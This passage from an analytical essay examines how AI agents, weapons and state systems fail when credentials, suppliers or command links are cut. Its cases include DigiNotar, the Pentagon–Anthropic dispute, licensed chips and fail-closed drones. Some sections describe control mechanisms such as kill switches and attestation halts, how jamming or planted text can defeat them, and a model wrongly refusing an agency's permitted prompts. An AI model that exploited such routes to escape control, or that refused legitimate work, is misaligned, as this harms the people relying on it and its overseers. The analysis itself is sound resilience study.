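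Two preparations made this possible. The card's built-in software already contained several sets of cryptographic routines, so an update could switch to a sound one without replacing the card. Estonians could also identify themselves with mobile-ID, a phone-based identity, which gained 26,000 users and reached 160,000. That was far fewer than the 520,000 cards people had used electronically over the preceding year, so mobile-ID could not have replaced the card for everyone.

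The Dutch government had neither time to prepare nor a backup when a company that issued its digital certificates was compromised in 2011. That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of certificates, which are digital records that let a browser confirm it has reached a genuine website. Government agencies also used them to exchange data securely. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that the intruder created 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on Gmail accounts, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19 but did not tell the government. The Dutch interior minister announced the problem at an emergency press conference in the middle of the night on September 2.

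The government held off on revoking every DigiNotar certificate at once, although that would have been more secure, because tax-filing software relied on the certificates and it expected immediate revocation to interrupt the flow of tax money. It took over DigiNotar's operations, replaced the certificates with other companies' certificates, and only then revoked DigiNotar's license to issue them for the state. In the meantime, it advised people to deal with the government on paper. According to Frantzen (2011) in *DigiNotar audit*, ministers also proposed leniency for taxpayers who filed late because of the crisis.

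Browser makers did not want to wait, since each day of delay left their users exposed to forged sites. A Dutch reader commenting on Frantzen's post pointed out that the ministers, in their letter to parliament, asked Microsoft to postpone an update that would reject DigiNotar's certificates, for the Netherlands only. The reader called this totally irresponsible because the forged certificates would keep working too. The objection is strong, but rejecting the certificates immediately would have cut off genuine government sites along with the fake ones.

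DigiNotar could not reliably tell genuine certificates from forged ones, because the intruder had deleted some of its records and it no longer knew which certificates it had issued. Browsers can ask a certificate company's server whether a certificate is still good. DigiNotar's server had been reporting every certificate as good unless it was on a list of revoked ones, so it would not catch a forgery that nobody had found yet. From September 1 it used a list of approved certificates instead and reported every unknown certificate as revoked. SpaceX later used an approved list in the same way for Starlink terminals in Ukraine.

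The practical damage was modest. A few municipalities had minor disruptions, and lawyers went back to exchanging physical documents with the courts. DigiNotar went bankrupt within three weeks. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, still calls the incident the first digital disaster in the Netherlands and blames, among other things, the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage.

An unconfirmed claim of a break-in can be disruptive. Someone who took credit for the DigiNotar attack also claimed to have broken into GlobalSign, another certificate company. GlobalSign stopped issuing certificates while it investigated and decided the following week that it was safe to resume. An adversary could make a similar claim about whoever issues credentials to a ministry's AI agents, perhaps leaking one stolen file to make a larger theft believable.

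Governments still sometimes disconnect their own systems. In July 2025 the Dutch public prosecution service took all its internal systems offline because of a critical software flaw (DutchNews.nl's *Prosecution department goes offline due to software “weakness”* (2025)).

### What if nobody can go back to paper?

Paper only partly explains why these governments kept working. The failures also left many systems untouched. Ukraine's attackers hit one ministry's registers, and the Daejeon center held over a third of the 1,600 systems that the South Korean government spread across three sites. Most of the blocked decisions could also wait. Postponing an apartment purchase for a month harms a family, but the state can survive it. An attacker who hit several ministries at once, during a mobilization or a bank run, would strain the paper fallback much more than any of these cases did.

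Paper worked as a fallback because officials' authority did not come from a computer. A Ukrainian registrar could sign a birth certificate by hand, and the law recognized the signature. An AI agent's authority consists entirely of its credential and the records other software can check. It could draft a paper certificate, but a person would have to sign it, and that person would need to know the rules well enough to decide the case without the agent's help.

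Some services had lost their manual fallback before AI agents arrived. Estonia's authority wrote in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that the identity card served close to 5,000 public and private services, and that for most of them, checking identity face to face and signing by hand was no longer an acceptable alternative. Estonia responded by developing more electronic alternatives to the card. South Korea's finance ministry did something similar when it fell back on its own passwords and codes. Agents could also use a second electronic route like this, provided it did not depend on the same data center as the first.

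Agents would also change how quickly an office recovers. Let *a* be the number of applications that arrive each day, *m* the number that staff can decide by hand during an outage, *c* the number that the office can decide each day once its systems are back, and *T* the length of the outage in working days. The time needed to clear the backlog is

$$t = \frac{T(a-m)}{c-a}$$

A hypothetical permit office receives 1,000 applications a day and loses its computer systems for 20 working days. On paper, a clerk can decide 8 cases a day. Before automation, the office had 50 clerks, who could decide 1,100 cases a day with working computers. After automation, 5 clerks remain, and AI agents can decide 5,000 cases a day. If a clerk has to approve each of the agents' decisions, and each clerk can approve 30 an hour for eight hours, the limit falls to 1,200 a day.

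| Office | Decided by hand each day | Backlog after the outage | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clerks, no agents | 400 | 12,000 | 120 |
| 5 clerks, agents decide alone | 40 | 19,200 | 5 |
| 5 clerks approve every decision | 40 | 19,200 | 96 |

Agents that decide alone would clear the backlog in a week, so the automated office may well be better overall for routine permits. During the outage, however, it can handle only 4% of applications instead of 40%, which is a serious weakness if some are for emergency fuel or the release of a prisoner. Requiring human approval removes most of the advantage in recovery without enabling the office to process more applications by hand.

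South Korea is likely to meet this problem early, because the committee wants to rebuild the government's systems for what it calls AI-native public services. Its plan ranks systems by how quickly they must be restored after a disaster. The resident register would have to return within an hour, while the budget accounting system and Onnara, where officials approve documents, would have one to five days. An expert on the committee's task force objected that the interior ministry's proposed limits, including the five days, were too generous for cloud systems. Officials who can approve documents on paper could manage five days without Onnara, but a ministry whose AI agents act only on approvals recorded there would be unable to work until it was restored.

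The plan also requires agencies with backup systems to hold a realistic recovery drill at least once a year. The drills follow the example of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state company that cuts power to its own headquarters without warning to see whether its backup center takes over. A company official told the task force that such drills depend on the organization's head being willing to interrupt real services. A drill for backup computers would not show whether the remaining staff could still decide a permit application by hand, so a ministry that relied on AI agents would have to test that separately.

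## Could a supplier's off switch become the target?

If a supplier can switch off a customer's AI system, the customer's enemies have a reason to target the supplier. Suppose the company that wrote the drone's software can disable the drone remotely in case of theft. An enemy who breaks into the company's control server, or blackmails an employee who can use it, could ground the whole fleet without going near a drone. A government with legal power over the company could order it to ground the fleet. If the drone needs regular permission from the company to keep operating, an enemy may only have to cut the connection.

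People arguing about "kill switches" often fail to distinguish three kinds of control. A supplier may be able to stop a system immediately, let it stop working by not renewing an expiring permission, or only refuse updates. An enemy's gain depends on which of these the supplier has, and on whether the enemy controls the supplier or only blocks it.

| The supplier's power | If an enemy controls the supplier | If an enemy only blocks the supplier |
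|---|---|---|
| Stop at once: the system runs on the supplier's computers | It stops at once | It stops at once |
| Stop at once: the supplier sends a shutdown command | It stops when the command arrives | It keeps running |
| Let it lapse | It stops when the current permission expires | It stops when the current permission expires |
| Refuse updates | It keeps running but falls behind, or receives a harmful update | It keeps running but falls behind |

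If a machine stops only on command, blocking the supplier's signal won't disable it. Blocking helps only a thief who wants to keep a stolen machine working. An attacker who controlled updates could disable drones with a malicious one, much as the intruder's commands disabled Viasat's modems.

Suppliers can also limit a service without switching it off, as the Starshield speed cap of October 2026 showed. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* describes how these choices appear in a crisis as settings for bandwidth, service tiers and throttling. A commercial operator using its ordinary contractual discretion can end up deciding which military unit stays connected.

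### What the Pentagon feared from Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, brought the question before the US courts. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used a version of Claude built for national security work, under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in early March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

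Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also warned of hidden backdoors. In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon said Anthropic might act if it felt that its "red lines" were being crossed.

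In one of the two incidents Michael had in mind, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael said the question made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

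Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Requiring a call would have made the company an authority source, and an enemy could have blocked the call by cutting a phone line. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restriction. If the call had failed, the model would have kept running, though the Pentagon would have risked a breach of contract.

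### What could Anthropic do on a classified network?

Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Evidence in the California case shows that once the company hands a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model is static, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. A monitoring tool in the government version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene.

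This evidence came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. The Pentagon did not rebut it, even though the models ran on networks that the Pentagon or its contractors controlled. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under one of the two laws. She found that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoors and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

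Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The objection has some merit even if no off switch exists, because a commander who is unsure whether a tool will work when needed has to plan for the possibility that it won't.

The government won under the other law, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas answered the point about the kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority did not think Anthropic had bad motives, but held that the law did not require them. Judge Karen LeCraft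 Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering subversion and deception, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed in November as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, but the exclusion stands in the meantime.

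### Could an enemy use the same routes?

Katsas was worried about a supplier's power over updates. The Pentagon could keep using an old model that works, but it would fall behind opponents with newer ones. An enemy who gained access to a supplier's training process could also make the next version worse at some task that matters in war. Testing is the main defense, and *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that the Pentagon does too little of it. The Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, but it has not added the staff or infrastructure to evaluate them that quickly.

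Katsas also took seriously "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model can do this without any signal from its supplier if its training leads it to refuse a task. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. An enemy might try to provoke refusals, for instance by planting text that makes a lawful task look like a prohibited one. This would resemble the authority-denial attack that Shajari describes, in which false alarms cause a system to withdraw its own permissions. Such an attack could work against any model that refuses some requests, whoever supplies it.

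### Moving to other suppliers

The Pentagon has responded by buying from more companies. In May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. On September 10, about a week after the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude, he estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

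Toh and Mullins (2026) are more skeptical in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. They wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, which it was reportedly struggling to remove from critical systems. But the press reports they cite for that struggle are from March. Michael's figure is more recent, though he had a strong incentive to present the move as a success.

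Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. On the first day of the campaign against Iran, US Central Command used the system to draw up and rank about 1,000 targets, Kane and Chaudhry report. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Even after calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth ordered it to keep providing its services for up to six months, which suggests that the Pentagon did not think it could manage an immediate cutoff of the kind an enemy would try to cause.

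Having eight suppliers helps only if the work can move between them. Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, so every model inside Maven still depends on one company's platform. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a bill that would give the Pentagon some warning. It would require AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more to report suspected incidents affecting the availability of their models, and to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours.

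### The June shutdown

Anthropic could not switch off a model on a classified network, but it could switch off the models it ran for commercial customers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality (ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*), so it complied by shutting off both models for every customer, including Americans (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

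Anthropic announced the shutdown on June 12. On June 30 it announced that the government had relaxed the controls and that global access to Fable was back (Fortune, 2026). Between those dates, the government let US organizations it considered trustworthy use Mythos again, which amounted to an approved list. Ukraine had compiled such a list before SpaceX cut off unregistered Starlink terminals, so most legitimate users stayed connected. Anthropic had no list when the order arrived, and it cut off all users although the order barred only some.

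EFF, a digital rights group, criticized the June order partly because it took the best models away from security teams trying to fix flaws before attackers found them. The order would also have been hard for outsiders to assess, because the government had not published it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. An enemy might be able to provoke a similar order, perhaps by misusing a model in a way that alarms the supplier's government. A military that rents a model running on a foreign company's computers is exposed to this kind of order, but one that holds its own copy, as the Pentagon did, can keep using it.

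### AI chips that need a license

Even an army with its own copy of a model needs chips to run it. Some researchers want advanced AI chips to stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licenses. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (Petrie, 2024) describes one version. The regulator signs a license that allows a particular chip a limited amount of use. The chip's built-in software verifies the signature with a key stored on the chip and tracks how much use remains. When the license runs out, the chip stops until it receives another.

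The scheme is "offline" because the chip does not have to contact anyone while working. The owner could bring the license in on a memory stick. But the chip needs protection against owners who tamper with its software, reinstall an older version or reset the counter. Petrie thought that existing chips might support this through a software update, and acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat it, although they would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

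Proponents mainly want to limit misuse. A smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out, and a regulator could refuse to renew the licenses of a company training a dangerous model without permission. Border checks have no effect on a chip that has already crossed.

An attacker would disable chips more slowly by disrupting expiring licenses than by triggering a remote switch. Suppose each license lasts 90 days and the owner renews it every 30. If an enemy destroys the licensing office, every chip keeps working for at least 60 days, and all have stopped by day 90. That is probably enough time to set up another office, provided a copy of the signing key survives. As with a drone's credential, a shorter license limits misuse but leaves less time to recover.

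Someone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips but could not cancel licenses the regulator had already issued. The harm to legitimate owners would come afterward, when the regulator had to replace the key in every chip. If the manufacturer had fixed the key permanently in the hardware, the regulator could either keep accepting the thief's licenses or stop issuing any, which would eventually shut down every chip.

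### Nvidia's objection

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over its H20 chip. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied this in an August blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and argued that its chips should never have such features.

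Nvidia called built-in controls "permanent flaws" and a gift to "hackers and hostile actors" in a post covered by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. A hardware flaw may last as long as the chip, whereas a manufacturer can fix software with an update. The post also lists uses of Nvidia's processors, including medical scanners, air traffic radar and city traffic systems. An attacker who found a way to trigger a shutdown feature common to all of them could do a great deal of damage. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that Washington can disable.

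Supporters of on-chip controls had already answered part of Nvidia's argument. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) argued that such controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and proposed operating licenses instead. An offline license has no shutdown command for a hacker to steal, so Nvidia's argument is much stronger against remote switches than against licenses. But the licensing check could still contain a flaw that stops a chip early. Even if the license works perfectly, the owner still depends on the regulator's goodwill, which matters a great deal to a foreign army.

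Some US proposals go further than others. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* mentions a 2025 proposal for location checks and "boot restrictions", which could keep an unapproved chip from starting. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, was milder. It would require export-controlled advanced chips to verify their location, and would order a study of further security mechanisms. A location check can help officials find a smuggled chip, but it does not let anyone turn the chip off.

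### Does the F-35 have an off switch?

European governments had a similar argument about the American F-35 fighter jet in 2025. After the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it that March, politicians in countries that had bought the jet or were considering it asked whether Washington could switch it off. The Pentagon's F-35 program office said there was no kill switch, and Swiss and Belgian defense officials also denied that anyone could ground the jets remotely. No public evidence contradicts them.

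The buyers do depend on the United States, however. Foreign air forces manage maintenance through American logistics software and draw spare parts from a shared pool that the US government controls. The F-35 also needs mission data files to help it recognize enemy radars and other threats, and most foreign operators rely on American facilities to produce them. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defense electronics company, told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumor, but that it would be much easier to ground the aircraft through the mission planning system. Refusing support in this way would leave European air forces some time to react.

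If all American support ended tomorrow, a working F-35 could probably still take off the next day. Over the following weeks and months, more of the fleet would sit waiting for parts, and the remaining jets would get worse at recognizing new threats. An enemy could try to cause the same slow decline by attacking the logistics network or the laboratories that prepare the jets' threat data.

Israel negotiated the right to install its own systems on its F-35s and do more of the maintenance itself, which makes it less dependent than most buyers. Other countries can stockpile parts, but stockpiled mission data is less useful because it goes out of date when an enemy changes its radars. The drone's target-recognition software would have the same weakness, because an enemy can repaint or disguise its vehicles much faster than it can replace a radar.

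## What does stopping without authorization cost?

When a jammer or a supplier cuts a drone off from its headquarters, the drone needs a rule for what to do next. The usual recommendation is fail-closed, which means the drone doesn't fire. That is easy to defend when the target is a parked truck that will still be there in an hour, but much harder when a missile is on its way to a ship. An enemy can also choose to cut the link when waiting will do the most harm.

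### The argument for inaction

The case for fail-closed weapons rests on three claims:

1. Nobody can undo an unauthorized strike, whereas a force can usually carry out a delayed strike later.
2. Silence is not consent, so a commander who hasn't answered hasn't approved.
3. An attacker who can only make weapons refuse gains delay, but no control over what they hit.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the general idea in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper about shared computers. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, a system refuses access unless it has a positive reason to grant it. They were mainly worried about mistakes. A programming error that locks out a legitimate user gets fixed because the user complains, but one that lets in someone who should have no access may go unnoticed.

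This reasoning only partly carries over to weapons. A wrongful refusal on a shared computer does little harm because someone can soon correct it. A jammed force also notices at once that its drones won't fire, but that doesn't stop the jamming. Which failure is safe also depends on the danger. Many electrically locked exit doors unlock when the power fails, because their designers worry more about people trapped in a fire than about burglars.

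In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli applied the principle to weapons, proposing that they "fail toward inaction". Before a high-stakes action, the weapon would wait a limited time for authorization and abort if none arrived. Oktenli argues against arrangements in which the weapon acts by default and a supervisor can veto it. If the weapon finishes before the supervisor has time to look, nobody with authority has made the decision.

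A veto is also easy to jam. If the drone treats 30 seconds of silence as a yes, an enemy can take away the commander's veto by blocking the link for 30 seconds. Silence could mean that the commander is still thinking, has refused in a message that never arrived, or is dead, so the claim about consent is the strongest of the three. But it doesn't rule out pre-delegation, because a commander who authorizes a strike before launch, in case the link fails, has consented.

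An attacker who jams a fail-closed system can gain more than delay. Suppose an army hides its real tanks in a wood and puts inflatable decoys in a field. If it jams the enemy's drones over the wood but not over the field, the drones will use up their missiles on decoys, and every strike will have a valid approval. The army cannot make a drone hit something its commander never approved, but it can choose where to block strikes.

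### What does US policy require?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has no general rule for a lost communications link. Its latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. Systems that cannot do so "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

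Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area was new in 2023. The Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are free to roam anywhere indefinitely.

Suppose the commander approves a strike on one vehicle, within ten minutes and inside a box two kilometers across. If the vehicle leaves the box or the time runs out, the drone must break off or request new instructions. If the link fails in the third minute, the rule still allows the drone to fire, because it is within its limits and a person chose the target. The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't require the human to stay reachable until the missile lands. A commander who wants the drone to stop when the link fails has to make a working link one of the mission's limits.

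The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was more explicit than the 2023 version about "degraded or lost communications". It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that the weapons would not start choosing their own targets when they lost contact. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets an operator has selected. The 2023 text has no such sentence about lost communications, and Scharre's line-by-line notes do not comment on its removal.

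Removing the old sentence may matter less than it seems. A drone that chooses its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 text a weapon with such a mode needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The 2012 version also allowed officials to approve weapons outside the standard categories, and both versions allow a waiver of the review for urgent military need. Still, the old sentence was a plain requirement that engineers could build to and testers could check.

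The directive doesn't treat refusing to fire as automatically safe, either. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but it only requires designers to make mistaken strikes acceptably rare while still meeting the mission's aims, not to eliminate the risk with a weapon that never fires. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that never engaging might be the right outcome for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. They disagree partly about whether a strike that didn't happen is a failure, as the Pentagon may see it, or what a good rule should produce, as Human Rights Watch may see it.

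The text may soon change, if it hasn't already. NSPM-11's deadline for a new version passed on September 3, 2026, and annual reviews are to follow, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Blycha and colleagues looked for a new version in November and found none public. An opinion article published the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, argued for building human control into the weapons instead of only redefining them.

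In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that rapidly updating the directive could endanger US troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The House version of the annual defense bill also instructs the Pentagon to update the directive, but gives it more discretion than the Senate version does, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

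A new version would have to reconcile two of the memorandum's aims. The memorandum calls for preserving the chain of command, which favors weapons that wait for approval. It also demands that nobody be able to disable the forces' AI systems, an aim that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also highlights. This second aim favors weapons that don't wait, because anyone with a strong enough jammer can disable a fail-closed weapon that has a single command link.

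### Can an enemy create a sanctuary by jamming?

Oktenli himself raises the main objection to fail-closed weapons in a second article, published in August (Oktenli, 2026). The objection is that an enemy who knows a weapon loses permissions when its links and sensors degrade will jam continuously and create a sanctuary.

Suppose an enemy parks an ammunition convoy in a valley and switches on jammers around it. Every drone that enters the valley loses contact with headquarters and, with it, permission to fire. The enemy doesn't have to shoot down a drone or decode a message, and the convoy is protected for as long as the jammers run. This protection becomes more valuable as the opposing force replaces artillery and crewed aircraft with drones that need approval in flight. The most serious problem is that the tactic works only against a side that requires authorization, since drones that don't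 need approval can fire without a command link.

In Ukraine, the Starshield speed restrictions of November 2026 reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory. They involved no authorization check, but they may have protected that territory in a similar way.

Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors, navigation and communications, and that full permission to fire does not defeat those attacks. He writes that it "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would let a jammed weapon continue useful tasks that need less certainty, such as tracking a target or moving to a better position.

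This is a good reply to anyone who wants the weapon to carry on as if nothing had happened. But the sanctuary still exists, and the reply doesn't establish how great a military disadvantage it creates. The reply also works best when jamming spoils the weapon's own view of the target. An enemy might block only the command link and leave the drone's camera working perfectly. The drone could then identify the target as reliably as before, and only the commander's wishes would be uncertain. A narrow approval given before launch can remove much of that uncertainty.

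The sanctuary might also be much smaller than the objection suggests. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose headquarters transmits with power *P* from a distance *d*, and the enemy's jammer has power *J*. The jammer blocks the drone's reception within a radius of roughly

$$r = d\sqrt{\frac{J}{gP}}$$

where *g* is how many times stronger than the signal the interference must be before the message is lost. If headquarters is 40 kilometers away, the jammer is equally powerful and *g* is 1, the sanctuary has a radius of 40 kilometers.

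Suppose those figures describe a link that carries 2 megabits a second, enough for video. A signed approval of about 500 bytes, sent over one second, needs a 500th of that data rate. If the radio spreads the approval across the same band of frequencies, it can survive about 500 times as much interference. The jammer's radius then shrinks to 1.8 kilometers. To cover the original area, the enemy would need a jammer 500 times as powerful, or about 500 jammers of the original size.

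The formula leaves out hills and directional antennas. The commander also has to see the target before approving a strike, and a picture takes more data than a signature. However, the picture is received at headquarters, much farther from the jammer. The calculation is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that a force should design its approval link separately from its video link.

Continuous jamming also makes the enemy's transmitters easier to find. A force could attack them with artillery, or with missiles that home in on radio signals and strike targets a commander approved before launch. The convoy could still drive away before the force destroyed the jammers. A sanctuary therefore protects moving targets much better than bridges or bases, but militaries buy AI drones in large part to attack moving targets.

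### When waiting is irreversible too

Oktenli's argument is weaker for a ship or a base under missile attack. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 meters above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 meters. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 27 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second, it reaches the ship about 90 seconds later. If the ship's defenses need approval from shore and the enemy is jamming the link, a fail-closed rule keeps them from acting and the missile hits the ship.

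Stopping is then as irreversible as acting, because nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. The attacker still gains only delay, but a 90-second delay is enough. The claim that silence is not consent still applies, but the captain can consent in advance by switching the defenses to automatic when an attack looks likely.

Oktenli recognizes part of this. He writes that a short-range defensive system facing a saturation attack (many missiles at once, to overwhelm it) needs different rules for regaining permission than a loitering munition near civilians. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. But he doesn't work out the rules for the defensive system.

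The Pentagon's directive makes a similar exception. It exempts some defensive weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. These weapons can defend bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. Human Rights Watch, which criticizes much of the directive, accepts that this exception may be legitimate. Exempt weapons must still follow the general rule of staying within their commanders' limits.

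The Pentagon widened the exception in 2023. Scharre explains that the earlier version required the weapon to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now it can protect a base from somewhere else on the network. Its supervisor may depend on a link that an enemy can jam, and the directive does not specify what the weapon should do if the link is jammed. A fail-closed rule would leave the base undefended, while a fail-open rule would let the weapon keep shooting with nobody able to stop it.

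Acting by default in self-defense risks hitting friendly forces. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had permission to fire without asking. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how often real attacks and false alarms occur.

Designers need to ask what would be lost if a system waited for authorization, and how soon. The answer doesn't depend only on whether the system is attacking or defending. A strike on a missile launcher that is about to fire at a city is an attack, but delaying it could lead to many deaths. An air-defense gun that guards an empty depot can wait because little would be lost.

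| Action | If nobody authorized it | If a legitimate action has to wait an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Drone strike on a parked fuel truck | People may die by mistake | The truck is probably still there |
| Drone strike on a launcher preparing to fire | People may die by mistake | The launcher fires |
| Ship's defense against a missile | A friendly aircraft may be shot down | The missile hits the ship |
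| Payment to an office supplier | The money may be gone for good | The supplier is annoyed at most |
| Payment for a hospital's emergency fuel | The money may be gone for good | The generators may run out |

A single default for all five actions would be wrong for some of them. The finance ministry can safely let its payment agent fail closed for most suppliers, but it should arrange another way for an official to approve payments for the hospital's fuel.

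### A design that halts every agent

Some designers of AI authorization systems choose to stop everything. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, describes a scheme for AI agents in hospitals and other regulated settings. A protected part of the computer holds the current rules and prevents the model from producing an action that breaks them. Every 60 seconds, it must confirm with an outside authority that it is running the right software and rules, a step called attestation. If *t* is the current time, *t*<sub>last</sub> the time of the last confirmation and *E* the permitted interval, then

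$$t - t_{\text{last}} > E \;\Rightarrow\; \text{deny every action}$$

In Sharma's example, a regulator halves the maximum dose of a children's cancer drug. An agent that hasn't received the change could recommend twice the new limit. Stopping the agent is sensible as long as doctors can still prescribe without it.

Sharma acknowledges that an attacker could exploit this rule to keep every agent in the affected area halted, "crippling operational availability", by jamming the network or misdirecting traffic meant for the attestation authority. Sharma recommends several routes to the authority and a backup in another region, but concedes that these only reduce the risk.

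In the example, 5,000 agents each make 100 recommendations an hour. Sharma calculates that the 60-second interval allows at most about 8,200 recommendations under an outdated rule. If the attestation authority became unreachable for an hour, the same interval would block more than 490,000 recommendations, most of which would probably have been fine.

Sharma also used software to explore all 324 possible states of a simplified model of the design, and none allowed a forbidden action. This result is useful, but a system that refused everything would also pass the test. Sharma's other check was that every new rule eventually reaches the agents, which doesn't guarantee that legitimate actions eventually go ahead. Sharma also assumes that every network failure eventually ends, but a determined jammer can prolong one. In the paper's table of threats, Sharma rates the remaining risk from a long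 network failure as low. That rating is reasonable for the risk of a forbidden action, but not for the risk of a stoppage.

Sharma lists medical monitoring and power grid control among the settings where safety should come before availability. They are poor examples, because stopping is often unsafe in both. An agent that stops watching a patient's heart rhythm cannot raise an alarm, and a grid needs constant adjustment to avoid blackouts. A hospital could use the scheme for drug doses and still need a different default for the monitors.

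### Two outages without an enemy

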